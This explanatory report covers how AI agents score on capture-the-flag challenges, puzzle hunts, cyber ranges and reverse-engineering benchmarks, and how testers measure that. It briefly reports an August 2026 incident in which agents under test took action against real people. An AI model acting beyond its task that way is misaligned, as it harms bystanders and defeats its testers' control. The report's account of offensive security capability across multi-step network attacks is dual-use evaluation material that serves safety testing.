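# How well AI agents do on expert-level puzzles and capture-the-flag challenges, and what still defeats them

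## What these challenges are and how an agent attempts them

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a computer-security puzzle with a short string of text, the flag, hidden inside it. The player receives a file, a server address or both, finds the weakness that the designer planted, and uses it to get the flag, which proves that the player solved the challenge. Hackers have held a CTF contest at the DEF CON conference since 1996, and universities, companies and military academies now use the format for teaching. In the last few years, researchers have also given these challenges to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to find out how much skilled security work the models can do alone. Puzzle hunts, which are unrelated to security, are used in a similar way to test general reasoning.

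### Flags, categories and contests

Most contests announce in advance what a flag will look like, such as the word "flag" followed by text in curly brackets. *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, explains that this lets players know at once that they have finished and lets a program award the points without a judge. The text in the brackets is either random or a phrase, often a joke about the solution. Players enjoy the jokes, but someone who has recovered half of one can sometimes guess the rest.

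Five categories turn up almost everywhere:

- Web: the flag sits behind a website, and the player looks for a mistake in the way its pages handle what visitors send.
- Cryptography: the player breaks a weak cipher, or a sound one that somebody has used badly.
- Reverse engineering: the player has a finished program without its source code and works out what it does.
- Binary exploitation, which players call "pwn": a flawed program runs on a remote server, and the right input makes it release the flag.
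- Forensics: the player digs the flag out of a damaged file, a disk or a recording of network traffic.

A very easy cryptography challenge might consist of the single line "iodj{wrb_erdw}", made by shifting every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. The player could try all 25 possible shifts but doesn't need to, because the first four letters must decode to "flag". That means shifting each letter back by three, which gives "flag{toy_boat}".

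If the designer swaps the letters by an arbitrary table instead of a fixed shift, there are 26 × 25 × 24 × ... × 1 possible tables, about 4 × 10^26, which is too many to try one by one. A solver has to notice something about the text, such as a very frequent letter, that rules out nearly all of them. Checking the answer is no harder than before, since the scoreboard still compares two short strings. In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, Wei names this gap between solving and checking and gives sudoku and crosswords as everyday examples. Wei thinks it matters a great deal for AI now that reinforcement learning (training by reward) works well. When a puzzle has a checkable answer, a program can give the reward as many times as the trainers like.

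Contests have two main formats, Jeopardy and attack-defence. In Jeopardy, the more common format, the organisers set separate challenges, teams solve them in roughly any order, and the highest total score wins. In attack-defence, each team has machines running flawed services and must repair its own while breaking into the other teams'. Teams earn points at regular intervals for the machines they hold, usually only while the services stay up, so they can't win by switching the flawed services off. According to CTFtime, a website that lists contests, attack-defence came first. Jeopardy is much more convenient for testing AI because its challenges have no live opponent, so researchers can reuse them unchanged with different models.

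### Puzzle hunts and cyber ranges

In a puzzle hunt, teams solve a series of puzzles that come without instructions, and the answer to each is a word or phrase. Much of the difficulty is in working out what kind of puzzle it is. A small example, titled "Heads Up", has five clues: a desert animal with a hump; the start of the day; a sour yellow fruit; a sea creature with eight arms; the opposite of over.

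The clues are easy (CAMEL, DAWN, LEMON, OCTOPUS, UNDER), but the solver must then work out what to do with the five words. "Heads" in the title hints at first letters, which gives C, D, L, O, U. These have 120 possible orders, two of which are ordinary words, COULD and CLOUD, and "Up" shows that the answer is CLOUD. Once somebody proposes CLOUD, it looks obvious and a program can confirm it by exact match, but solving the clues carefully would not have suggested taking first letters. Larger hunts combine such answers in a metapuzzle. If three neighbouring puzzles gave SUN, STAR and OUT, the metapuzzle's answer might be BURST, which makes a longer word with each.

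Researchers built the EnigmaEval test set from 1,184 old hunt puzzles with text and images, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks. The normal puzzles come from hunts for beginners and the hard ones from events such as the MIT Mystery Hunt. Solvers score only if their final answer matches exactly, so one who works out every clue but misses the last step gets no credit.

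A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the player has to chain many steps to reach a goal. It works like a row of locked drawers, each holding the key to the next, with the flag in the last. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, built a range called The Last Ones, a copy of a corporate network that takes 32 steps from first look to full control. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. The report also says single challenges were not enough because even the expert ones test skills in isolation, while a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines.

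Length alone makes a chain hard. A player who gets each step right 95% of the time, with no retries, would finish all 32 steps in about 19% of attempts (0.95^32). Agents can usually retry a failed step, so their odds are better. Testers can also give partial credit on ranges by counting the steps completed. AISI points out that its ranges are easier than real networks in one respect, because they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

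### The agent's loop

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or contact a server. An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. The harness is the software that runs the loop and sets its limits.

Suppose an agent attempts the shifted-letter challenge. The harness gives the model the challenge text and a list of tools, typically a command line, a way to run short programs and a way to submit an answer. The model writes some reasoning and then a request to run a program that prints all 25 shifts. The harness runs the program on an isolated machine and adds the output to the record of the attempt. From the updated record, the model picks out the one line that begins with "flag" and submits it. The checker confirms that the flag is correct, and the attempt ends. On harder challenges, commands more often lead to error messages or dead ends, and the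 model uses each result to choose its next step, perhaps hundreds of times.

The transcript is the record of an agent's attempt. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome in its guide to testing agents. Its example is an agent that says it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. A flag prevents such a false claim from counting as success, because the agent scores nothing without the right string.

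The harness matters more than one might expect. During PicoCTF 2025, a contest for high-school students, Anthropic staff sometimes typed challenges into an ordinary chat window and relayed Claude's suggestions by hand, and sometimes gave Claude direct access to a computer with standard security software. Progress was slowest during the chat periods. This was a single contest, not a controlled experiment, but a large effect is plausible because relaying text by hand is much slower than letting Claude run commands directly.

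The harness also manages memory, because a model can hold only so much text at once and a long attempt exceeds that limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI, describes a harness that replaces the older part of the record with a summary written by the model whenever the running text passes 130,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). This harness also lets the model submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. Blind guessing would not find a random flag in 999 tries, but a lucky guess might find one like "toy_boat".

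The agent also has a token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write in one attempt. The AISI study set it at 50 million tokens for a CTF challenge and 100 million for The Last Ones. Although the answer is only one line of text, the model rereads the record at every turn, so a hundred turns over a record of 100,000 tokens already come to 10 million. If the budget is too small, the model can fail for reasons that have little to do with skill. All ten models that AISI ran on its CTF challenges were still improving when they reached the cap, so even 50 million tokens did not show the most they could do.

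*AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark of simulated networks, gives the agent up to 500 rounds on one of its tasks, with instructions to use as many as possible. It reports each result for a model and harness together. GPT-5.5 runs in OpenAI's Codex, while Claude Opus 4.7, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro all run in Claude Code. The three models in Claude Code can therefore be compared directly, but a gap between GPT-5.5 and any of them could come from the model or the harness.

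### With and without a person

An attempt is an autonomous run if nobody helps the agent after the opening instruction. Steering is anything a person adds after that, such as a hint, a correction or a decision to stop. Anthropic's entry in a March 2025 contest between AI systems and people, run by the training platform Hack The Box, was a clear example of an autonomous run. The researcher in charge was moving into a new apartment that day, started the script 32 minutes late, and went back to carrying boxes while Claude solved challenges. At the other extreme, the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* describes testers who pick a hard task and work with the model to find out what it takes to solve it. Both are sensible things to measure, but success in the second case is partly due to the testers.

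A correct flag does not show whether a person or an agent found it. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, faced this problem when they ran contests for teams using language models. They sorted entries into human-in-the-loop, where people talk with the model and often run the tools themselves, autonomous, and a hybrid of the two. Every team had to submit its conversation logs or agent transcripts, and a correct flag earned no points without the steps leading to it. The rules let people start, watch and stop an autonomous entry. On a strict view, even stopping it counts as steering, because a person who abandons a hopeless attempt and starts a new one has made a decision for the agent.

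### How hard, and how often

Difficulty has no natural unit, so testers mostly measure it by human performance. One measure is the time a skilled person needs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) uses these times to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes with a stated reliability. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of its tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest, which may be too high or too low. The evidence is weakest for long tasks, where it matters most, because only six tasks take eight hours or more and AISI has few human timings for those. The time horizons also come from runs capped at 2.5 million tokens, a twentieth of the limit in the larger CTF tests.

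The other option is the share of human teams that solved the challenge. Contests already record this figure, and many use it to set points through dynamic scoring, which makes a challenge worth less as more teams solve it. In the Hack The Box contest, the one challenge that no AI team solved was also the hardest for people, with about 14% of human teams solving it. The share depends on which teams are counted. PicoCTF 2025 had 10,460 teams, of which 6,533 solved at least one challenge. If 650 teams solve a given challenge, that is 6% of all teams but 10% of those that solved at least one. The share also depends on who entered, so a 14% solve rate at a student contest indicates a very different level of difficulty from the same rate at a DEF CON qualifier.

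Neither scale fits AI models especially well. AISI warns that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard. McFadyen and colleagues instead rank tasks by how often models solve them. This works for comparing models but doesn't show how hard the tasks would be for a person.

Success rates need as much care, because the same agent on the same challenge may succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday. The usual figure is average success, the fraction of all attempts that end with the flag. Some reports instead count a challenge as solved if the agent succeeds at least once in k tries, a measure that goes by the name pass@k. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

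1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.2 and k = 10 that gives 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. McFadyen and colleagues use a stricter count, under which a model has to solve a task in at least two of its five attempts before the task falls within its "reach". Here is how one agent, with a 20% chance on every try, would look under different rules:

| What the tester reports | Figure |
|---|---|
| Average success | 20% |
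| At least one success in 5 tries | 67% |
| At least two successes in 5 tries | 26% |
| At least one success in 10 tries | 89% |
| Success in all of 5 tries | 0.03% |

Each of these numbers is useful for some purpose. An attacker who can try all night cares about the fourth row, and a company that wants a dependable tool cares about the last. But scores of 89% for one system and 20% for another don't show that the first is better unless both were measured the same way.

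The formula usually fails when applied to a published average. One reason is that tries are seldom fully independent, since copies of one model tend to follow the same false lead. The larger reason is that p applies to a single challenge, while a published average covers a whole set. For example, two agents might both average 20% on a set of ten challenges. One has a 20% chance on each challenge, so with ten tries at each it will solve about nine of them. The other always solves the same two and never solves the other eight, so with ten tries at each it will still solve two.

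## Scores on fixed sets of security challenges

A fixed set is a collection of challenges that testers give unchanged to each model so that they can compare scores. Once the best models solve nearly every challenge, the set is saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish those models. Most of the sets in this section are saturated or nearly so.

### Early sets: InterCode-CTF and Cybench

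InterCode-CTF (2023) used challenges written for high-school students. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 harder challenges, which it describes as professional-level, from four contests held between 2022 and 2024. It also records each challenge's first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took in the original contest. These times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

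Without hints, none of the eight models tested, which included GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved a challenge that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. Most attempts at the quicker challenges succeeded. The cutoff is surprisingly sharp given that solve time is a crude measure of difficulty, since a team may set a challenge aside for an hour while it works on others.

The harness may have caused some of the failures. The Cybench agent kept only its opening instruction and its last three exchanges in memory, far less than AISI's more recent harness keeps. Zhang and colleagues also split each challenge into a series of questions, such as which file contains the flaw, to see how far a failing agent had got. In one run GPT-4o got that question wrong, but the next question named the file, and the agent then captured the flag.

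Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, kept scoring low for longer. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four such models from 2025 scored between 17% and 27% on Cybench, with ten tries at each challenge. Llama 4 Maverick, the weakest, passed 7 of the 40 challenges. None of the four was at the frontier, so these scores are weak evidence of the limits of frontier models, though the report uses them that way.

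Zhang and colleagues hoped that Cybench would stay relevant for years, but by late 2025 David Slater, a co-founder of the security-testing firm Armadin, had called the public cyber benchmarks "totally saturated". Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that Slater's agents had beaten all of them within four weeks. Armadin has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI also retired its internal CTF set because it was saturated, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

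### The AISI suite

AISI's suite had 95 challenges in spring 2026 and has since grown to 96. They cover reverse engineering, web exploitation, cryptography and the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* defines the four difficulty levels by the experience a person would typically need, and counts the challenges at each level in a 70-task subset that AISI uses for comparisons over time:

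| Level | Experience a person would need | Tasks in the subset |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Every frontier model has solved all the basic tasks since at least February 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.5 scores 99% on the practitioner tasks. On the expert tasks it averages 71.4%, compared with 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. Before April 2025, no model could complete any expert task.

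The Decoder describes the gap between the top two models, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, as within the margin of error. AISI gives each model five attempts at an expert task, and all four averages correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 105, which would fit 21 tasks. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72 times. In an earlier report, AISI gave Mythos Preview 73% on its expert tasks, which differs from the model's newer score by more than the gap between the two models.

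With only 21 tasks, the average depends heavily on which tasks were chosen. The standard error of a 71.4% average could be as large as √(0.714 × 0.286 / 21), or about 10 percentage points. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than this suggests, because all of them attempt the same tasks. The 19-point lead over GPT-5.4 is probably real, but the 3-point lead over Mythos Preview is almost no evidence of a difference in ability.

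Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 solved one reverse-engineering task in 10 minutes and 22 seconds. AISI thinks a human expert might need about 12 hours, or about 70 times as long, according to the same report. A single task is too little evidence to apply that ratio to security work in general.

Scores for newer models come from other sets. One is a set of 22 self-contained "Atomic" challenges from Irregular, a security firm that helped build AISI's advanced tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them. Its average success rate was 100% in both finding and exploiting flaws and simulated network attacks, but only 52% in evasion.

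AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after an incident it disclosed in August 2026, in which agents under test took action against real people. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Its December results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) come from a simulated network, not the suite.

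### How a time horizon is fitted

An average score depends on how many easy and hard tasks the testers included. Time horizons are meant to avoid this dependence by expressing a model's ability as the length of task it can complete.

The usual method takes every attempt, notes whether it succeeded and how long the task takes a human expert, and fits a logistic curve. This is an S-shaped curve on which success falls from near 100% on short tasks to near 0% on long ones. The horizontal axis is the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two counts as the same distance as going from eight to sixteen. The formula is

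P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × log₂(h / t))),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and s is the slope. The term log₂(h / t) is the number of doublings by which the task is shorter than h. The fitting procedure picks the values of h and s that make the observed successes and failures most probable.

Take an invented agent with a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling:

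| Human time for the task | Doublings below 8 hours | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3 | 86% |
| 2 hours | 2 | 77% |
| 4 hours | 1 | 65% |
| 8 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 16 hours | −1 | 35% |
| 32 hours | −2 | 23% |

A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing that by the slope of 0.6 gives about 2.3, so the 80% horizon is about 2.3 doublings below 8 hours, or about 1.6 hours. The same agent's horizon therefore depends on the required success rate, and at 99% it would be between two and three minutes.

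The agent's 80% horizon also depends on the slope. If its success fell twice as steeply, at 1.2 per doubling, the 80% horizon would rise to 3.6 hours, while the 50% horizon would still be 8 hours.

AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, if those tasks resemble the ones in AISI's suite.

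### Doubling times, and why the method ran out

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. A doubling time of d months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year:

- At 8 months, 2^(12/8) is about 2.8 times a year.
- At 4.7 months, 2^(12/4.7) is about 5.9 times a year.

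Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would grow in a year to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one.

AISI based its February estimate on a small number of models, but the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when it left out any one of them. Results from METR, a non-profit that estimates time horizons for software engineering, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months on its own tasks. Either rate could change, and AISI says that its fitted curve is not a prediction.

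Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above both trends, but the method could no longer measure by how much. The longest task in the suite takes a human 12 hours. Even under the token cap, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take a human 8 hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them and solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted the cap.

If a model succeeds on even the longest tasks, a logistic curve fitted to its results cannot show where its success rate starts to fall. With a slope of 0.6 again, a true success rate of 95% on 12-hour tasks would put the model's 80% horizon at about 73 hours, while a rate of 99% would put it at about 490 hours. A handful of attempts on six tasks cannot distinguish these two rates, so they cannot show which horizon is right. In practice the fit is even less certain, because without failures the slope is unknown too.

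AISI already makes the tasks artificially hard by using the low token cap and a simple harness. This is partly to keep results comparable with those of older models, and partly because success rates without the cap are too high to calculate a horizon. The published horizons of the newest models are therefore best read as a sign that their true horizons are longer than this suite can measure, even with these limits. Measuring them would require much longer tasks and timing human experts on them, which is slow and expensive.

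### SRE-Bench: programs without source code

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) makes a harder set of reverse-engineering challenges by using bigger programs. It argues that sets drawn from old CTF contests, including Cybench, consist mostly of entry-level challenges whose solutions are often public. Two years earlier, the Cybench paper had described its challenges as professional-level.

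Experts spent more than 5,000 hours building SRE-Bench. They wrote 19 programs from scratch, averaging about 17,000 lines of code each. The programs include games, file compressors, device firmware, network software and harmless imitations of malware. The experts compiled each program in different ways and added layers of protection against analysis to many of the results, producing 262 versions. Each version has six automatically graded tasks, and an agent must complete all six to solve it.

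In one round of tests the models ran with no budget limit and with their cyber safeguards, which make them refuse some security work, switched off:

| Model | Solved at the first try | Solved within four tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 68.7% |

These are each model's results at its highest reasoning setting, which controls how much it writes before acting. At the medium setting, GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 5.8% of the challenges on the first try, about a tenth of its best score.

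GPT-6 Astra failed on 126 of its 1,048 attempts. The failures cluster on particular programs, mainly the games, where the task is to find hidden behaviour that normal play never reaches. It solved 191 of the 262 versions on all four tries and failed every try on two. If the failures had fallen at random, it would have solved about 157 versions on all four tries and would almost always have solved every version at least once. On the games written in the programming language Rust, it succeeded in 36% of first tries and solved 94% within four.

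The 99.2% also depends on having a grader. On 69 versions, GPT-6 Astra produced both correct and incorrect submissions, and the private grader picked out the correct ones afterwards. An analyst studying unknown malware has no such grader. The dependence matters less in a CTF contest, where the scoreboard checks each flag.

Spence and colleagues also tested models as customers get them, with safeguards on, using a standard harness and limits of 500 steps and six hours. GPT-6 Astra refused so often that only 181 of its 262 runs counted. It solved 149, which is 82% of the runs that counted and 57% of the whole set. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 80 versions and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 60.

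GPT-5.5 solved 10, or just under 4%. This is the same model that scored 71.4% on AISI's expert tasks. The two tests differ in their harnesses, their limits and the all-six rule, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a gap this large needs some explanation. An experiment with three file compressors offers a partial one:

| Program | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | Cost per version |
|---|---|---|---|
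| New, about 1,100 lines | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | $0.90 to $1.60 |
| Public program with about 200 lines changed | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | $2.19 to $2.78 |
| New and full-sized | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | $24.37 to $31.45 |

Both models did perfectly on a small unfamiliar program and on a program that was mostly public code. Their results differed only on the program that was both large and unfamiliar. These results cover just one kind of program, but they suggest that a set of small challenges can make models look more alike than they are.

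The protective layers had a similar effect. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 5.33 of the 6 tasks without them, second only to GPT-6 Astra, but 0.32 with them. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 4.69 to 2.50, while GPT-6 Astra dropped by only 0.10, although each task it completed cost 50% more.

Removing the names that programmers give to functions cut the scores of the four weakest models by 50% to 71% but made no difference to GPT-6 Astra's score. Spence and colleagues infer that weaker models rely more on these names than on the program's instructions. Compiler optimisation, which rearranges a program to make it faster and has long made programs harder for people to analyse, hardly affected the strongest models.

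### How far open-weight models lag

Open-weight models matter because their developers cannot withdraw them or monitor their use. AISI measures how far they lag behind closed models by finding the earlier closed model with about the same score. On its 70-task subset, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performs about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matches Claude Opus 4.5, which is five months older. On the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 is nearly seven months behind, though AISI treats that as weaker evidence because it has few networks to test on. The overall lag is therefore 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

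If horizons double every 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open models can. The open models are cheaper, though. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the same comparison between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

AISI warns that the narrower gap doesn't show whether open models will soon repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The next test was Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. AISI examined the model with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models, which The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*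 describes as consistent with a lag of 4 to 7 months.

The open models look weaker on SRE-Bench. In the customer setting, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 2 of the 262 versions and GLM-5.2 solved none, at $26.60 per attempt. These results can't be converted into a lag in months because Spence and colleagues did not test the older closed models that would be the natural comparison. But they suggest that a lag measured on short, self-contained tasks may understate the lag on longer ones.

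### What a score on a fixed set can support

Fixed sets provide the best evidence that progress since 2024 has been very fast. They are also good for comparing models under the same conditions, unless the scores are near the top or bottom of the scale. A near-perfect score gives only a lower limit on ability, and near-zero scores can hide real differences between weak models. On SRE-Bench, GPT-6 Astra has a near-perfect score, and several of the open-weight and older models score near zero.

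Scores also depend on the harness, the token budget, the reasoning setting and the safeguards. They may overstate a model's skill if its training data included a challenge or its solution, which researchers call contamination. GPT-5.5 scored well on separate tasks but finished The Last Ones, a long chain of tasks, in only 2 of 10 attempts when AISI first tested it.

Every challenge in these sets has a solution that the testers have checked, and this seems to be the hardest limitation to remove. Zhang and colleagues wrote a working solution script for each Cybench task, and Spence and colleagues have a reference solution that earns full marks for every program. An agent is therefore always right to keep trying. Ordinary software may have no flaw within reach, and part of an expert's skill is deciding where to look and when to give up.

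## Simulated networks and real software without a planted flaw

The fixed sets have short tasks and guaranteed solutions, and security testers have since tried to remove both limits. Cyber ranges link dozens of steps into one long attack. Zero Energy, a range AISI built in 2026, and FrontierCyber, the security firm Irregular's benchmark of real products, also have no planted route. The best agents now solve more than a third of the FrontierCyber challenges and complete the ranges, though nobody has yet defended a range against them.

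### What a long attack adds to a single challenge

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* says that a full attack can take an expert weeks or months, and calls each focused step within it an atomic task. A CTF challenge is about the size of one atomic task. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order, choose between branches or repair their own errors. Short tests miss these failures because they end before errors can build up.

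Planning over many hours depends partly on memory. Suppose an agent finds a password in its first hour that works on none of the machines it can reach. Five hours later, it gets into another part of the network, where the password would work. By then, the harness may have summarized the early record several times. The password helps only if it is still in the summary and the agent thinks to try it again.

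Recovery from errors matters even more. An agent that is 95% reliable at each step has only a 19% chance of finishing 32 steps without retries. With one retry for each failure it notices, its chance rises to 92% if it notices every failure and 43% if it notices half. A test of single steps would give the same score in both cases, because the agent is equally good at the individual steps.

CyScenarioBench, Irregular's benchmark of long scenarios, uses attack trees to locate such errors. An attack tree maps the possible routes through an attack and lists what must be true before each step. Graders can then see where an agent chose a poor branch or planned a step that the state of the network made impossible. Irregular bases the scenarios on real incidents but builds new networks for them and keeps them private, so that they can't have appeared in a model's training data. Some scenarios include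 monitoring tools that react to the agent, or simulated employees who vary in how careful they are. Irregular concedes that its measurements of how errors accumulate are still coarse.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is a 32-step range that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. According to The Decoder, it has four subnetworks and about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network but no login details, and must move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery.

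Three reports from spring 2026 give these completions:

| Date of report | Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| End of April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | Not completed |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The Decoder reported one of the two counts for GPT-5.5, from AISI's first test, and AISI published the other in May. AISI gave no reason for the change. It may have tested a different version, since The Decoder labels the OpenAI model in AISI's May chart "GPT-5.5-Cyber", or it may have made ten new attempts. An agent with a 25% chance of finishing could easily succeed twice in one set of ten attempts and three times in the next, so the difference between the counts matters little.

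The same caution applies to Mythos Preview's improvement from 3 completions to 6. If both versions were equally likely to finish, the later one would still lead by at least this much in about 18% of such comparisons. The completions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely, because no model had finished that range before.

In a long attack, a small gain in reliability at each step can double the completion rate. If every step were equally hard, an agent that finishes 30% of attempts would get each step right 96.3% of the time, and one that finishes 60% would need 98.4%.

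The first version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, according to AISI, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16. Three of Mythos Preview's ten attempts completed all 32 steps, which raised its average. The other seven must have averaged about 18 steps, just past the middle and only slightly further than an average attempt by Opus 4.6.

On Cooling Tower, the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-style part of the network, so AISI warned against concluding from the failure that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

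### What larger token budgets do

Before late 2025, testers had little reason to give agents more tokens. Older models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so longer attempts mostly just cost more. In the tests reported in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and up to 1,000 turns at Irregular. The newest models, released in November 2025, kept improving at budgets where older ones had levelled off. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

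AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, another 25 points would take 25 times as many tokens again, or 1.25 billion. A larger budget can therefore reveal a great deal of ability that a smaller one misses, but hard tasks soon become expensive to test.

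For now the costs are modest. AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average at the 50-million limit, and none reached $60. Irregular's ranged from under $1 on easier challenges to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest. Irregular proposes comparing budgets by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Here is how it might look for an invented agent that makes 100 attempts at each limit:

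| Spending limit per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | $100 | $100 |
| $10 | 25 | $925 | $37 |
| $100 | 30 | $7,425 | $248 |

The cost per success falls as long as extra spending turns failures into successes, then rises once most of the money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular found the same pattern in their own data. An attacker on a budget would choose the middle row, but a tester who wants to know what the agent can do regardless of cost needs the last row.

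In April, the first version of Mythos Preview was still completing more steps of The Last Ones as it approached the 100-million-token limit, and in May AISI expected recent models to improve beyond that limit. But in a more detailed analysis in June, McFadyen and colleagues found that only three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score, and the later version of Mythos Preview at a high one, short of all 32 steps.

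McFadyen and colleagues count a model as still improving if it gains at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the second half of the budget. This is a low bar. Going from 50 million to 100 million tokens is about 0.3 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so a gain of 0.3 points is enough. With five attempts at 32 steps each, one extra step in one attempt adds 0.6 points. Mythos Preview counts as level, so its attempts must have gained essentially nothing from the last 50 million tokens, and a shortage of tokens probably didn't stop the ones that failed.

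The benefit of a larger token budget also depends on the kind of task. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on average on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Going from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks. They also compared one long attempt with several shorter ones using the same total budget. Splitting the budget helped least on tasks where the agent's actions have lasting effects on its surroundings. Actions on a network clearly have such effects, so a tester with a fixed number of tokens should probably prefer a few long attempts on a range to many short ones.

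### Zero Energy: a range with no planted route

AISI designed the Zero Energy range to stay difficult for some time. It simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The simulated company follows many standard defensive practices, unlike the weakly defended one in The Last Ones.

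Zero Energy also has no route that its designers left open on purpose. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to find out whether models could discover and exploit a way through such a network without help. If every agent had failed, the reason could have been that the network was secure, whereas testers know that an agent that fails on The Last Ones has missed something.

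Two of the three models that AISI tested found a way through. The results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), and the times and costs from Constantin:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

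Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, roughly a third of its median time and cost. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

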